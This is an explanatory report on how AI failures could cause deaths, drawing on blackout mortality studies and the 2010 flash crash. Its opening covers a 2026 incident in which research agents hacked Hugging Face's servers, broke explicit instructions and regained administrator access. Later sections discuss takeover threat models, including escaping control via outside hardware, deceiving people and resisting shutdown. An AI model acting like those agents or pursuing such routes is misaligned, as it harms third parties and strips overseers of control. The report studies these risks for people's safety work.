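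OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

None of these systems controlled equipment that could injure anyone, so the incident provides little evidence about whether agents could kill. The terms of the outside investigation also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

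There is no evidence that any agent kept running after someone shut it down. The coordinators that stopped on July 12 did not return, and some of the remaining agents waited when the credentials stopped working. But on July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI stopped all use and training of the original research model on July 25.

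#### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had turned off some protections to measure what the models could do. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, the standard instructions in OpenAI's products, or a second model to review risky actions. The research model was a prototype that the company never planned to release. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

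This makes a repeat by a public product less likely, if the result holds up outside the company. However, one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others, so the number of agents matters as well as the rate. In the example of 30,000 agents, a hundredfold reduction would cut the chance that at least one finds the shortcut from 95% to 3%. With three million agents at the reduced rate, the chance would again be 95%.

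### Amodei's botnet warning

*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, used the incident to argue for slower AI development in an essay published on September 12, 2026. He accepted that nobody had been hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control, according to the passages in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework, but the warning does not include a death toll.

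The period he named runs from March to September 2027. He was predicting what a swarm could do, so it would not prove him wrong if no swarm did it in 2027.

His scenario assumes that agents become much more capable while remaining about as misaligned. Some critics think the July behaviour was an avoidable mistake. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that security was extremely lax and that the agents did exactly what their training had taught them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the hack negligence.

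OpenAI's findings about its training partly support Misra, although the agents also violated explicit instructions about how to complete the task. If the causes were lax security and badly designed rewards, developers can fix them, but every leading developer would have to. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

A takeover of the whole internet would also require weaknesses that agents could exploit almost everywhere. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls such a takeover nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. The CrowdStrike outage supports her view, since it reached less than 1% of Windows computers. But it still caused disruption around the world, so a swarm could do serious damage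 without taking over the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, argues that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact.

Computing power is another constraint. A traditional botnet costs little to run because it uses other people's devices, but AI agents need a model and powerful chips. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can cut off its users, and attackers who use a freely downloadable model still have to pay for computing.

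Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, suggests in Hürriyet Daily News that an AI could escape its developer's control by renting or hacking hardware elsewhere. Neither report on the July incident describes agents moving their model to outside hardware. But developers may have less control than Lee implies, because a few agents could write and direct ordinary malware that needs no AI on the hijacked machines. The July agents did something similar on a small scale when they used a simple control program to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

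Finally, a persistent botnet would have to survive attempts to remove it. Hugging Face locked the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. In Amodei's scenario, thousands of organisations would have to do the same, some of them without a capable security team.

Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would happen, and Greg Notch of the security company Expel dismisses the idea as "far-fetched" for that reason. The criticism is fair for a takeover of the entire internet, but Madduluri's narrower scenario needs fewer assumptions. He thinks swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage.

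## How machine failure could kill people, and how many

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took over computers, but none of those computers ran anything that could hurt a person. Software can kill thousands of people only by acting through something physical, such as a weapon, a service they need to stay alive, or an economy that no longer feeds them. Researchers have measured how many people die in power outages, but they have to rely on models and history for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and on arguments alone for an AI takeover.

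### Loss of essential services

A blackout caused by a fault in AI control software would kill large numbers of people only if several other things also went wrong: operators failed to take over by hand, the outage outlasted the batteries and generators at hospitals and nursing homes, and help arrived too late. Each of these is an opportunity to prevent deaths. By comparison, the CrowdStrike outage disabled hospital computers but left the electricity on.

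No AI failure is known to have caused a large blackout, so the best guide to the toll is blackouts with other causes.

#### Blackouts in Spain and New York

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Officials confirmed eight deaths, seven of them in Spain. Hazards such as carbon monoxide and fire, which become more likely when people run generators or light candles indoors, caused four of the deaths.

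A count like this misses a heart patient who dies because an ambulance came late. Epidemiologists therefore estimate excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the event. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) trained three statistical models on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, accounting for temperature, public holidays and COVID-19. They tested the models on the first months of 2025 and used the best one to predict how many people would have died in the week of the blackout had it not happened.

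Deaths on the day itself were close to the prediction. Over that day and the next two, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted (95% credible interval 28 to 300). Women aged 85 or over accounted for 98 of them. Portugal had an estimated 6 extra deaths, but the interval ran from 65 fewer to 73 more, so the study detected no effect there.

Spain's own mortality monitor gave a similar but less certain figure. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Eleven other three-day periods in the same weeks of 2025 and five earlier years had a larger excess. The blackout also cut the monitor off for a few days from the registries that report deaths to it. In a longer failure, a government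 might not know how many people were dying until much later.

Over the whole week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate for Spain falls to 72, and the interval includes zero. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, so fewer died later in the week. The extra days also add noise, which could hide a real effect.

If we count only deaths, Spain's official toll of seven is far below the threshold of 50 in California's SB 53, but the estimate of 167 is far above it. Nobody can name most of the people included in that estimate, so it would be hard to prove in court that the blackout killed them.

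In August 2003, New York, a city of more than eight million people, lost power for up to two days. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites researchers' estimate of about 90 excess deaths, a 28% increase, with people aged 65 to 74 the most vulnerable. The researchers suggested that people had to climb stairs because the elevators had stopped, waited longer for ambulances and found pharmacies closed. Buildings with more than six floors lost their pumped drinking water, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Relative to population, the death toll was about three times Spain's. The weather may explain part of the difference, since Spain's blackout came on a mild spring day.

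Deaths caused by a power outage are hard to separate from deaths caused by the heat or storm that accompanied it. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* partly avoids this problem by comparing Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, since all of them went through the storm but only some lost power. Residents of homes that lost power had about 25% higher odds of dying within a week and about 12% higher odds of dying within a month. Nursing home residents depend heavily on staff and equipment, so these figures would exaggerate the danger to the general population.

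#### Hurricane Maria and the Texas freeze

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and left parts of the island without electricity for months. The first official death toll was 64. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) explains that a study for the Puerto Rican government later put the toll at 2,975, and that a review of estimates put it at 3,000 to 3,500. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* reports that the first official count was as much as 70 times too low. That would mean about 4,500 deaths, more than the review found likely.

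Doctors were a large part of the reason for the undercount. Many did not know how to record a hurricane's role on a death certificate, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*, and the health department later required all licensed physicians to take training on how to do so.

Cowan and colleagues used death certificates to count 18,510 deaths in the roughly six months from mid-September 2017, 1,650 more than in the same months a year earlier. This difference understates the toll because many people had left the island. At the previous year's death rate, the smaller population would have had about 16,300 deaths, which makes the excess about 2,200. Studies that estimated 3,000 or more used different baselines and different assumptions about how many people had left.

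Deaths from heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and sepsis all rose by more than 100, while deaths from cancer fell slightly. Kidney patients were especially exposed because many of them received dialysis at one of two sites, each serving 2,000 to 4,000 people. A single failure could therefore interrupt treatment for thousands.

Maria also flooded homes and blocked roads, so not all the deaths should be attributed to the loss of power. The same is true of the deaths in Texas in February 2021, when millions of people lost electricity during severe cold. The state counted 246 deaths, and BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 excess deaths.

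| Event | Length of the disruption | Estimated excess deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours, mild weather | 167 | 3 to 4 |
| New York City, 2003 | Up to 2 days, summer | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Several days, severe cold | 700 | 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Months, after a hurricane | 2,975 | 900 |

Spain's blackout affected far more people than Puerto Rico's but killed far fewer. An AI failure that cut power to a continent for an afternoon might therefore kill hundreds of people or a few thousand, while one that left one region without power, water and hospitals for six months could kill many more.

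#### Hospitals without computers

Hospitals can also lose their computers while the power stays on. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment to release them. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied older Americans who were already in hospital when such an attack began. They estimated that about 4 in 100 died, compared with about 3 in 100 normally. They also estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The total leaves out younger patients.

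American hospitals hold roughly half a million patients on an average day. If a fault in a shared AI system disabled every hospital at once, and one extra patient in a hundred died, about 5,000 more people would die. That estimate may be too high, because the one-in-a-hundred rate comes from Medicare patients, who are older and sicker than average. It may also be too low, because a hospital under attack can send ambulances to its neighbours, but here the neighbours would be disabled too. Paper records and staff who have practised using them would reduce the deaths.

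#### Would a year without power kill most Americans?

The claim that a year-long failure of the US grid would kill up to 90% of the population comes from discussions of electromagnetic pulse attacks, which could burn out electrical equipment. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a congressman took the figure from a novel. William Graham, who chaired a federal commission on such attacks, agreed with the range because he thought perhaps 30 million people could survive in a rural economy. This was his expert judgement of how many people the country could feed, and nobody had modelled the deaths in detail.

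The excess death rate in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria suggests a much lower number. At that rate, about 300,000 more Americans than usual would die in six months and 600,000 in a year. The claim that most Americans would die requires at least 170 million deaths, nearly 300 times the one-year figure.

After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from outside, and many residents could leave. If the entire United States lost power, other countries would have to send help on a scale that none has ever attempted. Deaths would probably rise unevenly, and could accelerate once cities ran out of clean water and food. Maria's death rate is therefore a poor upper limit, but the 90% figure depends on engineers restoring almost nothing for a year and nobody finding another way to distribute food.

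To keep a country dark for a year, faulty or hostile AI software would also have to wreck large numbers of transformers and other parts that take a long time to replace, or repeatedly stop operators from restarting the grid. Spain's grid was meeting 99% of demand by seven o'clock the morning after its blackout because the equipment still worked.

### Pathogens and nuclear war

Larger death tolls are easier to imagine when weapons are involved. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might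 use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. They did not consider whether an AI would want to do this.

#### Nuclear weapons

The report considers three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or an AI could gain unauthorized control of the weapons. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the report says that strict safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing a launch, but that this could change if governments bring AI models into the decision chain. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, identifies six ways AI in or around nuclear command systems could make escalation more likely.

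Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

That finding is about extinction, and it is compatible with billions of deaths. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, because soot in the atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The estimate comes from climate and crop models, and the amount of soot is uncertain. An AI would not have to do most of the killing itself. A convincing false alarm might be enough to start the war if people with authority over the weapons acted on it, but a person who doubted the alarm could prevent the war.

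#### Pathogens

Vermeer's team took pandemics more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find and kill them too. The team wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility" that this scenario threatens extinction, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

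A much less lethal disease could still kill millions. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19, which killed only a small percentage of those infected, caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. An AI could probably be responsible for something comparable only if people used it to develop a pathogen, then did the laboratory work and released it. In the RAND scenario, as ABC News describes it, humans still oversee and conduct the attack.

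Someone could interrupt this at several points. AI companies can refuse to help, and ABC News reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such research can also have legitimate uses, so the company may not have stopped an attack. Laboratories and suppliers could later notice suspicious work. After a release, disease surveillance, isolation and vaccines could limit the spread.

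#### Heating the planet

The team judged that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", although the team was unsure how AI would be instrumental in causing it. Producing that much gas would take a long time and a large industry, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

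#### What an AI would need

RAND's authors concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction in any of these ways unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping while it avoids detection;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died.

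Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he thinks it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

The last requirement offers only limited protection. Today's data centres would soon stop working without their staff and power stations, so an AI with a goal of staying in operation would have a reason not to kill the people who run them. But a terrorist using an AI assistant might not care whether the AI kept working. And an AI would not need to operate for long to help cause a catastrophe that killed a hundred million people and left everyone else alive.

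Nuclear weapons alone would probably leave survivors, but the report also considers how they could make extinction more likely in combination with a pathogen. If an attacker followed the pathogen with nuclear strikes on the places where survivors lived, the pathogen would not have to kill 99% of people. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory objects to RAND's framing of the problem, arguing that a conqueror seldom has to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of nine million. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill the rest of humanity by any means, including ones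 RAND never considered.

This is a good objection to treating RAND's three scenarios as a complete list. The Dutch example is weaker, because Germany already had an army in the Netherlands when it bombed Rotterdam. An AI would need some equivalent, so RAND's requirement for control of physical systems would still apply. The example also suggests that a takeover could kill relatively few people, and that the eventual toll would depend on what the AI did with its power.

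### Who would intend the killing?

RAND researchers think extinction by any of the three methods they examined would require someone or something to seek it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a way it might happen without that intent. The paper defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans and sorts cases by who, if anyone, intended to kill. A plan to kill only some people counts as intentional if it leads to the deaths of nearly everyone. The paper illustrates each category with a fictional scenario.

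| Who intends to kill | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots with legal rights take over the economy and politics; farms give way to solar panels and machines, and people starve |
| States | Countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically; small violations set off larger responses until a global war kills almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments; one of them releases pathogens after vaccinating its staff |
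| Individuals | People who want humanity to end rehearse an attack with AI in simulated worlds, then carry it out |
| AI | An AI takes over the internet, wins a war with human allies, builds an economy that needs no people and then uses humans as raw material |

Every case fits at least one category, because either somebody meant to kill or nobody did. The list is therefore complete, but that isn't evidence that any of the five is likely. The scenarios are meant to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and the paper deliberately leaves out solutions.

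The categories help show what might interrupt each kind of catastrophe. Disabling dangerous AI systems would do little to stop a government that had ordered its drones to retaliate, and a treaty between governments would not stop a small group of murderers. The scenario in which nobody intends to kill unfolds over years, and people see it coming, but by the time they protest they have too little money and too few votes to save the farms. Stopping it would mean acting while people still had economic and political power.

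Nearly all the scenarios depend on robots that can do most human work, including mining and manufacturing. Without such robots, the companies could not defy their governments and an AI could not replace its human workers. Only the attack by individuals might succeed without them. Parts of the military scenario are closer to the present, since armies already use autonomous or semi-autonomous drones, according to Business Today. But armies are still far from having tens of millions of drones that would keep fighting after their commanders had died.

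In the last scenario, the AI kills people to use the material in their bodies. Critch and Tsimerman treat this as intentional, although the AI may feel nothing like hatred. Researchers who all take the possibility of a takeover seriously have long disagreed about whether an AI with complete power would do this.

### Would a misaligned AI kill everyone?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think a misaligned one would wipe out humanity. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes MIRI's position that this would happen "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

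Soares sets out the basic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and can pursue its goals better with more resources. It could use the energy in living things as well as the far greater amount it might get from the sun. Even if it left living things alone, Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun to collect its energy. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. The AI would not keep people for trade once it could turn the same matter into something more useful to it.

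Soares compares humans to horses, which became much rarer after cars were invented. Some horses survive because people like them. An AI that cared about humans would likewise spare them, but he thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

#### The price of sparing people

In a reply to the post, Paul Christiano agreed that a takeover could well kill billions but put the chance at about 50%. He thought Soares had not considered how little an AI would gain by killing people. He estimated that keeping Earth habitable might delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month and reduce the resources it could eventually obtain by between a billionth and a trillionth. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on things like preserving the environment.

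Suppose an AI values human survival at a ten-millionth of everything it could gain, and sparing people means giving up a billionth. It then values human survival a hundred times more than what it would give up, so it should spare people. If it places no value on human survival, even the smallest sacrifice would not be worthwhile. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI would care about human survival a tiny amount or not at all.

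Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, took up the same reasoning in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. By takeover he means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, without getting it through honest trade with people. If that happens, he guesses, about 50% of people alive at the time will die on average, and the chance of extinction is about 25%. He considers three causes of death:

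| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion that makes Earth uninhabitable | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| AI that wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

Greenblatt bases his figure for industrial expansion on two estimates. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs are at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and roughly a 20% chance that a slight motivation will not be enough, for example because the AIs are impatient, make mistakes or are racing one another. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, or about a 70% chance that people survive the expansion. He then makes small adjustments, because some AIs might care a lot about people or might not want to expand quickly.

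If a takeover happens, the three causes together give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the average toll to about half of humanity, or four billion people. The possible outcomes range from almost no deaths to eight billion. If the chance of a takeover were 1%, the expected toll would be 40 million deaths.

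Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and the numbers are guesses. They are useful mainly for showing which guess matters most. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10–15%. If Greenblatt's 85% is replaced with 15%, people survive industrial expansion in about 12% of cases. Changing this one estimate, about the motives of machines that do not exist yet, makes the deaths of most people very likely instead of fairly unlikely.

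#### Where they disagree

Soares and Greenblatt agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Like Soares, Greenblatt thinks that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep humans alive would end up killing all of them. Soares did not dispute, in his replies to Christiano, that sparing people would take few resources, and he considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans.

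He doubted that this would save anyone. An AI might satisfy a slight preference for human-like things by making its own version of them, just as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it to remove wild animals' suffering. He counts remaking people this way as killing them. Greenblatt also counts some drastic changes to people as death, but he thinks AIs are more likely than not to have a motivation that would keep actual people alive.

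Christiano and Soares also disagreed about whether one AI would win quickly. Christiano thought the most likely reason for human extinction after a takeover was a conflict between powerful AIs. A delay of a few days might matter little to the AIs as a group, but it could make one of them lose the war, so none could risk being careful with Earth. Soares did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believed.

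Greenblatt and Christiano think a weaker AI might kill more people during a takeover than a stronger one, because it couldn't be sure of winning while those people were alive. A very powerful AI would have less to fear from people and could spare them at little risk. A failed takeover could also kill large numbers. Early, less capable systems therefore matter to any estimate of deaths, even if they could never take over permanently.

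Greenblatt's hope rests partly on stranger possibilities, such as an AI keeping humans alive because it expects to meet aliens who care about them and would pay for their survival. Soares also finds a version of this plausible, in which an AI stores copies of human minds and sells them. It is hard to see what evidence could settle how likely this is.

Neither side thinks the disagreement should change what people do now. Greenblatt thinks the deaths of a quarter of humanity would be reason enough to prevent a takeover, and Christiano called the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. But estimates of the death toll would differ by billions of people depending on which of those probabilities is used.

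### Is any of this possible with present systems?

Critics point out that nobody has described a convincing route from today's AI to human extinction. Business Today reports that one contributor to MIT Technology Review sees no realistic pathway based on current capabilities, while another is more cautious because some developments once dismissed as speculative have become increasingly plausible. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who called the July hack negligence, describes the doomsday scenarios as "sci-fi" and thinks they help AI companies recruit. ABC News reports that even Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could end humanity, has admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

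The usual reply is that the warnings are about future systems. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to predict the methods of something much more intelligent than they are. That may be true, but it makes the warnings almost impossible to test, because failing to find a workable method would never count against them. RAND's approach of listing the abilities any AI would need is more useful, since researchers can check whether systems are acquiring them.

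According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The report came out in February, before the Hugging Face incident in July, in which agents gained access to another company's servers. None of those agents is known to have survived a shutdown, and they had no factories, laboratories or weapons.

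The critics have a strong case that present systems could not kill everyone. They have a weaker case against a death toll in the hundreds or thousands, which an AI system could cause by triggering a blackout at a bad time. The blackouts in Spain and New York killed people without any weapon, superintelligence or intent to harm.

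## How fast the harm could grow

Spain's power grid collapsed almost at once in April 2025, but most of the excess deaths came after engineers had restored the power. A large AI failure would also involve three speeds that can differ enormously: how fast it spreads between machines, how fast people die as a result, and how fast operators detect and stop it.

### Three clocks

How fast a failure spreads depends on its route. A fault shared by many machines may take no time to spread, as when every machine that installed CrowdStrike's update had the defect from that moment. Cascades take longer, and one in Microsoft's email gateway took down more than 80% of its servers in just under two hours. Agents that act together have to find and instruct one another, but this can also be quick. OpenAI's agents posted over a thousand messages on their main board in its first three hours.

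Deaths usually take longer, because people can survive for a while without most of what machines supply. The times below are rough and assume that nobody helps.

| Danger | Typical time until people die | What could save them |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle or chemical plant goes out of control | Seconds to minutes | Very little once it has started |
| A home ventilator loses power | Hours, when its battery runs out | A generator or a hospital bed |
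| Drinking water stops | Days | Tankers and bottled water |
| A kidney patient misses dialysis | Several days to two weeks | Another clinic |
| A new disease spreads | Days to weeks after each infection | Isolation, treatment, vaccines |
| Food deliveries stop | Weeks to months | Stocks and outside supplies |

If a faulty update made thousands of self-driving cars accelerate at red lights, most of the victims would be dead before anyone could send a correction. Nuclear missiles leave almost as little time to respond, since they can reach another continent in about half an hour. The other cases allow some time to respond, but people can't always use it.

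Restoring power after a blackout usually removes the danger for most of those still alive, but people who are already infected with a disease can die after it stops spreading. Suppose a disease kills 1% of the people it infects, 18 days after infection, and the total number infected doubles every three days. The first 100 infections lead to one death 18 days later. By then infections have doubled six times, to 6,400, so about 64 people will die even if transmission stops that day, unless doctors find a treatment. Better technology may not make outbreaks easier to contain, because AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to each recipient.

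Operators have to notice a failure, work out its cause and act, and any of these steps can be slow. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the theft of data from Hugging Face. A blackout can also delay the death count, as it did in Spain.

### Doubling every six hours

Suppose a fault disables the computers of one hospital, and the number of disabled hospitals then doubles every six hours. After t hours the number is

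N = 2^(t/6)

One day contains four doublings, so the number grows 16-fold. Two days contain eight, so it grows 256-fold.

If staff notice the problem after a day and need 12 hours to stop it, the number of disabled hospitals grows from 16 to 64 while they work. Noticing six hours earlier would halve the final number to 32. Starting with two disabled hospitals instead of one would double it, as would noticing six hours later. Because the number doubles every six hours, each six-hour delay adds as many disabled hospitals as there were already.

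Growth like this can't last, because the fault runs out of hospitals to disable. A disabled hospital may keep passing the fault on at the same rate, but more and more of the hospitals it reaches have already failed. The standard model for this is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the number of vulnerable hospitals and r is the initial growth rate, which is about 12% an hour for a six-hour doubling time. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable hospitals that still work. With 5,000 vulnerable hospitals, the model gives these results:

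| Time since the first failure | Hospitals down with unlimited doubling | Hospitals down if 5,000 are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 | 16 |
| 2 days | 256 | 244 |
| 3 days | 4,096 | 2,252 |
| 4 days | 65,536 | 4,646 |

Early counts of failed hospitals are almost useless for predicting the total. If only 300 hospitals were vulnerable rather than 5,000, 15 would be down after the first day instead of 16, and no official could tell from that difference how many would eventually fail.

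Real failures may not follow this smooth curve. In an overload cascade, for example, if ten servers each run at 60% of capacity and four fail, the remaining six can carry the load by running at full capacity. If a fifth fails, the other five would each have to run at 120%, and all of them could fail together. Operators watching the first four failures might reasonably think the system was working well enough.

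Deaths also continue after the number of failed machines levels off. On the fourth day almost every vulnerable hospital is down and the failure has nearly stopped spreading, but patients keep dying until staff restore the computers or learn to work without them.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets provide good records of automated failures that moved faster than people, because exchanges log every trade. On May 6, 2010, US share indices that had already fallen more than 4% dropped another 5–6% in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and reported their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's executive summary.

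At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using manual trading and programs that factored in price and time. This program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, at any price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

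Few other buyers were left by 2:45. In 14 seconds, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more, because they were passing the same contracts back and forth. The price fell another 1.7% in roughly the same time.

At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to rise, even though the fund's program, which had triggered the fall, kept selling until about 2:51. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, though nobody can know what prices would have done without it.

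Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms switched to manual trading but could follow only some of the shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to sensible levels by about 3:00.

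The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. The same 20 minutes of confusion in a hospital system would cause permanent harm, because deaths cannot be reversed.

In its response to the regulators, CME Group (2010) defended the fund, saying that it had made less than 5% of the sales during the worst three and a half minutes and had sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The second point fits the regulators' finding that the program had sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by 2:45. CME and the regulators disagree about how much blame the fund deserves. CME had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but the regulators also credit the pause with giving buyers a chance to return.

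### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, nothing paused automatically at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes that day's events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the function that tracked whether Power Peg had bought or sold enough shares, and nobody had tested Power Peg since.

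When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million.

The firm had nearly an hour and a half of warning and a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

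Senior staff noticed a large number of shares piling up when the market opened, but they took time to work out why. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well and made the problem worse. Knight eventually stopped the orders itself, although the SEC's order does not explain how.

An automatic limit might have stopped the orders far sooner. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, and Knight's positions grew by more than that every second on average. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders.

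Automatic pauses suit markets because stopping trading for a few seconds does little harm. Pausing the software that runs a power grid could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent, so automatic pauses would not suit every system that could kill people. More generally, noticing a failure quickly is of limited use if the response has to wait for a diagnosis.

### Sudden catastrophe and gradual accumulation

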